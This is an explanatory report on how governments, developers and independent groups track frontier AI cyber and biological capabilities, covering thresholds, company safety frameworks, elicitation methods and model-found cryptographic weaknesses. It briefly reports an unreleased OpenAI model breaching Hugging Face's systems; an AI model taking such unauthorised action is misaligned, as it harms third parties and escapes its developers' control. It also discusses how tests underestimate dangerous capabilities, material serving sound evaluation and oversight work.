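# Keeping track of fast-changing AI risks: how cyber and biological capabilities are monitored, and why assessments go out of date

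## What is being tracked, and who does the tracking

AI capability monitoring means repeatedly measuring what the most advanced AI models can do, to find dangerous abilities before criminals or hostile states use them. Developers test their own models, and governments have also tested them since 2023, when they held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Much of the work concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. In both fields, a lack of skill has long held back people who would do harm, and a model can supply some of that skill.

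Models change within months, so test results go out of date, and most of the people who can examine a new model would not see its misuse. The vocabulary is also ambiguous, since a headline saying that a model "can hack" may refer to any of four things.

### Capability, uplift, risk and harm

A capability is something a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Its tests include hacking tasks of varying difficulty. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which a person with less than a year's experience could manage, in early 2024 and about half in 2025. These results come from a test environment in which no real network was harmed, and the score alone does not show whether real networks will be harmed.

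Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available means, such as internet search. Measuring it requires human participants as well as models. AISI had non-experts write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology experiment. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the probability of success depends on how often the internet-only group succeeded. If one in five of that group had succeeded, a little over half of the AI group would have; if one in fifty had, about one in eleven would have. AISI scored only the written protocols, which are some way short of a working experiment.

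A very capable model can give almost no uplift, if the person using it is already an expert or if a search engine would have served as well. So the result depends heavily on whom the testers recruit and what they compare the model with. The methods are still unsettled: comments on the draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

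Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and older industries quantify it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which specified safeguards or decisions are required. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out everything outside the model, including who wants to attack.

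The objection seems right. The likelihood of an attack depends on how many people would try, how likely each is to succeed with the model's help, and what stands in their way. A capability test helps estimate only the second of these, and only partly. In cyber, a model that can find a flaw in a program for an attacker can also find it for the defender. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written for governments, says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. In biology, an attacker needs materials as well as instructions, and the report says it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back.

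Harm is damage that has already happened, such as a hospital being locked out of its records or an outbreak. For cyber, there is real-world evidence of misuse, since AI companies' own security analyses describe criminals and state-associated groups using the models in their operations. The biological evidence comes mostly from tests of what models might enable. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons.

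People confuse these four ideas. Treating a test score as a risk estimate overstates what is known, and a year with few incidents is only weak evidence that models lack dangerous capabilities. Measuring "marginal" risk, the difference a new model makes relative to some baseline, can mislead in a subtler way. Developers choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each release is only slightly riskier than the last, absolute risk can climb without any single release looking alarming.

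### Why a model is harder to assess than a drug or an aircraft

A general-purpose model can do so many kinds of task that no list of its uses is complete. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with AI built for one function or domain. A drug regulator starts from a disease, a dose and a type of patient, and an aviation regulator from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Standard risk management also starts from the intended use. For a model that can both draft contracts and debug code, the intended use is close to "anything", and repairing a program takes largely the same skills as breaking into one. Assessors therefore also have to consider foreseeable misuse, and Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for anticipating it immature.

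One model may also underlie thousands of products. Other companies adapt it, connect it to their own data and sell the result in sectors that its developer never examined. This makes it harder to distinguish a system's maker from its user, and there is no standard way to list which products depend on which model. Tests of the model don't cover these products, and any ability or flaw that testers miss is present in all of them.

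Models can also develop abilities nobody planned, because engineers don't program their skills directly. They run a training process that adjusts the strengths of connections in a very large network until its output improves, and the network picks up whatever patterns help. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and researchers still understand the inner workings poorly. Testing is therefore partly how developers find out what a model can do, whereas tests on an aircraft mostly check whether it does what its designers intended.

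Nor does the object hold still after release. An airline that modifies a certified aircraft has to satisfy the regulator again, whereas a model can gain ability in several ways without anyone going back to an assessor:

- Further training can sharpen it for a particular kind of work.
- A better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps, can raise its performance without any change to the model.
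- A larger token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, can do the same, because the model has more room to work before it answers.

The scaffold, the software built around a model, can greatly affect how well the model performs in tests. AISI used a public set of software engineering problems to compare models in a minimal scaffold with models in the best scaffolds that outside developers had built. In late 2024, when the gap was widest, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Newer models in the minimal scaffold generally did not match the previous generation's best agent, so for a while, software that third parties wrote after a model's release improved results more than a generation of model development did. The gap narrowed in AISI's later tests, for reasons it could not determine. Any assessment of what a model can do therefore depends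 on the tools and budget of whoever tested it.

For these reasons and others, tests done before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. The problem is most severe for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because their makers cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

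### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data "can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma and say the purpose of their report is to ease it. They make no policy recommendations and do not say which mistake is worse, a question on which people disagree sharply.

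AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling at least every eight months or so. Researchers running an uplift study have to recruit participants, give them time to work, score the results and get through review. If that takes eight months, then on AISI's trend the study describes models that can handle tasks only half as long as current models can. The study is still useful, but readers need to know which models it covers.

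### Who can see what

Developers see the most, because they can test checkpoints (saved versions of a model) during training, run the model with its safeguards off, and examine how customers use it once it is public. They also have commercial reasons, including competition, to keep what they learn to themselves. Two governments run their own tests, but both depend on the companies' cooperation for early access. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy group, therefore overstates the case when it describes safety claims about AI as resting entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they selected.

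AISI, one of the two, has over 100 technical staff and what it calls priority access to top models. By the time of its trends report, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its methods include automatically marked question sets, uplift studies and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a whole attack. It publishes trends but withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks. However, the US government can cut off much of AISI's access to models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration asked American developers for a time in 2026 not to share new models with AISI before release, but had withdrawn the request by October.

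The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. This helps evaluators measure what a model can do, because they can learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have carried out the request.

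By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports and had no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual budget was about an eighth of AISI's, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials described an informal arrangement under which CAISI staff report to a White House office. Critics fear politics will soften the center's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it prominence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House outright.

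The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June 2026, set up a separate American process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, uses a classified test of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. It does not provide for an equivalent test in biology.

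Outsiders can check little of this. When officials finalised the tests in August, they did not immediately explain what metrics they would use or how they would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outsider is in a position to catch an error. The system is also voluntary, and in June Meta had not yet joined the federal review to which OpenAI, Google and others submit their models (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

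Independent evaluators have less access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, developed the method AISI adopted for measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Some developers have let METR examine models before release, on terms the developers set. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in computing power and test scores, relies mostly on released models and public data. Both publish much of what they find, so they are more useful to outside assessors than their limited access would suggest.

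Cyber and health agencies monitor the kinds of incidents in which harm from AI would appear. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sees intrusions and software flaws, and the June order gives it a role in a clearinghouse that works with industry to find and patch those flaws. A public health agency sees outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Neither can easily tell from an incident whether an AI model was involved, because that evidence is usually in a developer's logs, or may not exist if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own hardware.

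International scientific panels work furthest from the models. The *International AI Safety Report* synthesises existing research, and its 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations has its own scientific panel, with a broader remit. Such panels lose a source of evidence when a testing body stops publishing.

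In AISI's cyber tests, recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers without privileged access can therefore eventually examine in detail a model close to those AISI and CAISI tested privately, but by then attackers can too.

An assessor first chooses which capabilities to watch and what level of capability should prompt a response, then gets test results that reflect what a model can really do. The assessor next examines cyber and biological capabilities and looks for misuse already under way. The remaining decisions are when to reassess, how far to rely on expert reports written months earlier, and what to do when a warning arrives before the evidence is complete.

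## Choosing which capabilities to watch and setting thresholds

Nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do, so assessors need a short list of abilities that could lead to serious harm. They usually work backwards from the harm. They describe the steps an attacker would have to take to cause it, find the ones where most people now fail, and ask which of those AI could make easier. For each of these, they choose something to measure and decide, before seeing any results, what level would require action.

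The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, recommends writing out the path to harm as a detailed scenario that specifies the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, the stages of the attack and the amount of damage. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, according to Ziosi and colleagues. An organisation that skips this step will probably default to measuring the capabilities that already have tests.

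### One path, worked through

To lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom, a small criminal group has to learn enough about the hospital to plan the attack, get into its network, spread from the first computer to the records and their backups, and collect the money without getting caught.

Suppose, for illustration, that such groups get through these four steps with probabilities of 90%, 20%, 10% and 50%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.9%. A model that makes the first step certain raises this only to 1%, while one that raises the second step from 20% to 80% quadruples it to 3.6%. If the same model also raises the third step from 10% to 50%, the chance reaches 18%, twenty times the original. Assessors should therefore watch the second and third steps, and watch them together because the improvements multiply. The fourth step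 also stops many groups, but it depends on payment systems and police work, and a test of hacking skill reveals little about it.

Assessors rarely have such probabilities. The steps also aren't independent, since a group good enough to get in is probably better than average at spreading. The exercise is still useful for deciding where to look.

The next step is to choose indicators. To measure a model's ability to break in, a tester could record how often it finds real flaws in software it hasn't seen before. To measure its ability to spread, the tester could build a cyber range that resembles a hospital network and count how many stages the model completes without human help. A quiz on security terminology would be easier to run than either test, but few attackers fail because they don't know the terminology.

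The last step is to decide what happens when a model reaches the threshold. For example, if a model completes the whole simulated network in three of ten attempts, the developer will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it should be below the level that the assessor fears, because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

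### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A rule of this kind is called an if-then commitment, and the capability level that triggers it is a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published policies with such thresholds by 2025. The main argument for setting thresholds early is that a company with a finished model and commercial pressure to release it will find reasons to dismiss a worrying result. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish such a policy and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own policy.

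Companies differ in what they put on the list. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it fully:

- There is a plausible causal path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Tests can measure the capability in a way that closely follows the potential for harm.
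- At least one plausible threat scenario reaches that severity.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement passed. OpenAI put others, including nuclear and radiological capabilities, into a second tier for further research.

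Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber capabilities. The table paraphrases the two companies' wording.

| Threshold | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations |
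| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a threat with no human involved | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None |
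| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the scarce world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need for a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | None |

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds mitigations. The misuse levels cover cyber, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In September 2025, the company narrowed the definitions to the threats it thought needed the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the April 2026 revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains alongside the critical ones.

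As the table shows, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline. A baseline fixed in the past guards against the gradual rise in absolute risk described earlier, but the comparison becomes more artificial every year.

Most of the other key words, such as "meaningful" and "significantly", leave the decision to the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, called the High cyber threshold vague and objected to its focus on automation, because AI could make human attackers far more effective well before it replaces them. The objection is a good one. In the hospital example, the group needs help only with the two steps where it used to fail, even if the model couldn't carry out the whole attack.

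Even with a more precise definition, it may be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### What happened to the commitments in 2026

Anthropic has changed what it commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer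 stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

The collective-action problem is real, but outsiders could, at least in principle, check the old promise against Anthropic's behaviour. The new one depends on Anthropic's view of its competitors, which outsiders can't see. The biological thresholds have also changed. One that Anthropic added in March 2025 concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes, while the present wording for novel weapons, revised in May 2026, concerns a team that lacks a rare specialist. Anthropic has no published threshold for cyber capabilities, so outsiders can't check whether a model has reached one,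 although Anthropic does restrict what its general-release model, Claude Fable 5.1, will do in both cybersecurity and biology.

OpenAI kept its thresholds, and its models' cyber capabilities rose toward them. In late 2025 it began planning as though every new model might reach the High threshold in cyber. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, a set of hacking puzzles, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra.

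OpenAI's written rule for that case was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Some Astra training continued under new security requirements, but many Astra workloads stayed paused. OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident, in which another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, OpenAI, 2026).

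The "if" part of the commitment worked, because the Critical threshold led OpenAI to slow down at considerable cost, less than seventeen months after the 2025 critique had described that threshold as sounding "extremely high". But OpenAI had left the safeguards for Critical unspecified in 2025, so it had to define the stronger requirements when it already had the model, which if-then commitments are supposed to prevent. It also judged for itself when they were good enough. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, reported that the company was still working on a way to codify its new training practices.

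### How independent graders scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

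Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The graders also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
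| Treating risks, including continuous monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrate on risk categories chosen in advance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined tolerance, it is hard to explain why a threshold is set at a particular level.

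The percentages need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with good practices but a thin policy would score badly. They looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was. The scoring also involved judgement, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored highest. The low scores for unknown risks seem the most robust, because checking whether a policy includes a process for finding such risks requires less judgement.

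### Training compute as a cheap trigger

Testing a model against a threshold takes weeks of skilled work, so regulators and companies want an easy way to decide which models to test. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the obvious candidate. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and it has tended to rise with general ability. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 sets its cutoff for frontier models at 10²⁶.

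A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold.

Raw compute doesn't reflect improvements in training methods, so companies have also used "effective compute", which counts efficiency gains as extra compute. A developer that uses three times the compute with methods three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from work done after initial training. The second condition covered models that improve a good deal without a large new training run.

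Computation at the time of use makes training compute an even weaker trigger. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so if the 100-billion-parameter model works through 10 million tokens on one hard problem, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a millionth of what its training took and wouldn't trigger any training threshold, yet it may determine whether the model solves the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Training compute is still useful for deciding when to start testing a model, but a low figure is a poor reason to skip testing.

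### The capability that was not on the list

The clearest failure of a watch list so far came from mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the scheme's key strength, so breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of the expected 2¹²⁸. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model found the attack in 60 hours with about $100,000 of inference compute. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

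On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Three support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), from the cybersecurity news site The Record. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST, which sets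 the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

A separate discovery concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards. Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) explained why. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards are unaffected, but both have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

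Outsiders therefore have little to check. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid but saw no immediate threat. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. There are good reasons to withhold an attack on systems that people still use, but an assessor in a country without a briefing has to plan a costly migration on the word of two companies and two governments.

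OpenAI and Anthropic both track risk categories broad enough to include code-breaking, but the indicators they use are too narrow to cover it. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe software exploits and attack operations. A vendor can patch a software flaw, but a flaw in a widely used cryptographic scheme affects every product that relies on it, and replacing the scheme can take years. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, which could well include cryptography, but the company currently runs its evaluations for that threshold only on AI research.

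Such a gap is also hard to close because OpenAI's criteria require a tracked capability to be measurable, and nobody can write an answer key for an attack that no one has discovered. Capture-the-flag exercises often include cryptographic puzzles, but the designers put the weakness in each puzzle deliberately, so it is already known.

### Ways to catch what the list misses

One remedy is to track general ability as well as specific dangers. A broad capability index combines many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI's index, for instance, uses the pattern of scores to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. Such an index takes little effort to produce and is unlikely to reflect just one narrow skill. A sudden jump is a reason to review the watch list, but it doesn't show what to add, and the index may barely change when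 models gain an ability that matters to a few hundred specialists.

Open-ended probing by experts does give such hints. The developer gives people who know a field well a capable model, a generous token budget and no fixed task, and asks what they can now do that they couldn't before. The work on HAWK was close to this, with one researcher using one model on a real unsolved problem. When Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations in 2024, one reason it gave was that predefined tests may miss emerging risks. Probing is expensive, though, and its results are hard to compare from one model to the next. The results also depend on which experts take part. A team of virologists and penetration testers would probably not have found a weakness in a signature scheme, so when experts find nothing, it may only mean that the developer chose the wrong experts.

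The method that takes the least work is scanning new research, incident reports and developers' announcements for capabilities that models weren't expected to have yet. Scanning finds these capabilities late, but the warning can still be useful. For example, anyone who read about HAWK in July had more than four months' notice that models could find new attacks on serious cryptography, and could have started listing the encryption their own systems relied on.

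Of these methods, only expert probing could have found the weaknesses before an announcement, so it should get a fixed share of the testing budget even in years when it turns up nothing. The other two help decide what the experts should probe. OpenAI's second tier is a sensible place for what the experts find, because a capability can be monitored there until somebody works out how to measure it.

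## Getting a test result that reflects what a model can do

A test score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks can do those 30, at least under the test conditions, and might have solved some of the others with more time, better tools or another attempt. Testers often have only a few weeks before a release for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available and copy any tricks that other users discover.

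### The tester's choices

The token budget has become one of the most important choices in cyber tests. Testers used to assume that a larger budget would hardly change the result, because models got stuck early and wasted the rest. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this assumption began to fail with models from November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, each ran some of their private tasks with much higher limits (50 million tokens per attempt at AISI). Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the budgets typical in the field. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve a further 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

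Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. At that rate, the model would need nearly 200 million tokens to reach 40%. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average. An attacker with one target could easily afford that, but a tester who runs 100 tasks ten times each would pay about $10,000 for every model.

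More tokens don't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, but the increase varied widely between models. On a defensive exercise called BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score, though some other models cost more to run. AISI cites results from METR suggesting that the gains from larger budgets may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

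Irregular proposes using the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to decide when to stop raising the budget for each attempt. Suppose 100 attempts at $1 each produce one success, 100 at $5 produce 20, and 100 at $20 produce 25. The cost per success falls from $100 to $25 and then rises to $80, so $5 per attempt is the most efficient budget. But the model succeeds most often at $20. A state agency with one valuable target would probably pay for the extra successes, so a tester who stops at the most efficient budget can still underestimate the danger.

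Scaffolds and tools can matter as much as tokens, as AISI's comparison of minimal and optimised scaffolds showed. In an earlier study, RAND, an American research organisation, gave people AI chatbots from 2025 to help with hacking challenges. The chatbots produced no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested agents, which can run commands and react to the results themselves. It concluded that the AI of April 2026 puts offensive hacking within reach of far more people, including those without special expertise. Both the models and the tools had improved, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

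The number of attempts also changes the score. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which testers call pass@20. The threat determines whether the 5% or the 64% is more relevant. Someone searching a program for flaws on their own computer can try 20 times and see which attempt worked, but an intruder in a well-monitored network may get only one attempt. In biology, a novice with 20 different protocols may have no easy way to tell which one is right.

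Testers can also train the model further. A little training on similar tasks can teach it to use the test's tools properly or stop it from refusing, revealing abilities that prompting alone misses. With a lot of training, though, the model may learn the skill itself, and the result then reflects the newly trained model rather than the original. That result is still relevant if attackers could do the same training, as they can with an open-weight model.

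Testers should turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and leave them on to measure what an ordinary user can get from it. A tester who can't turn them off has to decide how to count refusals. In some of its tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get what it calls a conservative upper bound on performance. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary, suggests that this adjustment may have produced the few large jumps in Astra's scores on biological tests. The model's real ability could still be higher than the upper bound, because the adjustment corrects only for refusals and the test still counts it as a failure when the model runs out of tokens or lacks a tool.

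### How a larger budget changed one estimate

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Testers estimate how long experts take on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, applied this method to offensive hacking in 2026. Ten security professionals calibrated the estimates of how long 291 tasks take humans. According to the newsletter *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), which quotes the study, the 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024.

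Those estimates used 2 million tokens per attempt. With 10 million, the estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. That is about 1.8 doublings, equivalent to roughly ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling. Lyptus took this as a sign that it was still underestimating the rate of progress. If newer models make better use of large budgets, a small fixed budget lowers their estimates more than those of older models, and the trend looks flatter than it is.

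The 10.5-hour figure is less reliable than the 3.1-hour one. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so those tasks got a second attempt as well as a larger budget. On a task where the model succeeds half the time, a second attempt after each failure would raise its success rate to 75%, even without a larger budget per attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends a cleaner comparison: running the model once with a large budget, then checking which successes came before a lower limit. The 10.5-hour estimate also depends on extending the curve beyond the data, because the longest task listed in the summary takes an expert under seven hours. Three hours was probably too low for GPT-5.3 Codex, but the rerun doesn't establish by how much.

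An earlier version of the research shows how much the testing method affects the result. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalled estimating in June 2025 that the best models had a horizon of six minutes. Less than ten months after that estimate, Lyptus, which Peters had since founded, produced one about 30 times as long. At one doubling every 5.7 months, an increase of that size would take more than two years, so much of the difference probably came from the testing rather than the models. The first study gave models only one attempt per task, which Peters had already named as a weakness.

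The published study cost about $70,000, including roughly $10,000 for running the models and a similar amount for the experts, according to Peters's comment on the Manifund grant page *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Other groups could afford to repeat the study, which would be worthwhile because the estimate moved so much.

### What a success or a failure proves

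A success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. A model that breaks into a test network without help has shown it can do so, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability the testers didn't draw out. How much a failure proves therefore depends on how well the testers elicited the model's abilities.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the model has it, a thorough test would reveal it 90% of the time and a weak test 20% of the time. If the model fails the thorough test, the probability that it has the ability falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If it fails the weak test, the probability falls only to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%, so the assessor has learned almost nothing. In a report that gives only the score, the two failures look the same.

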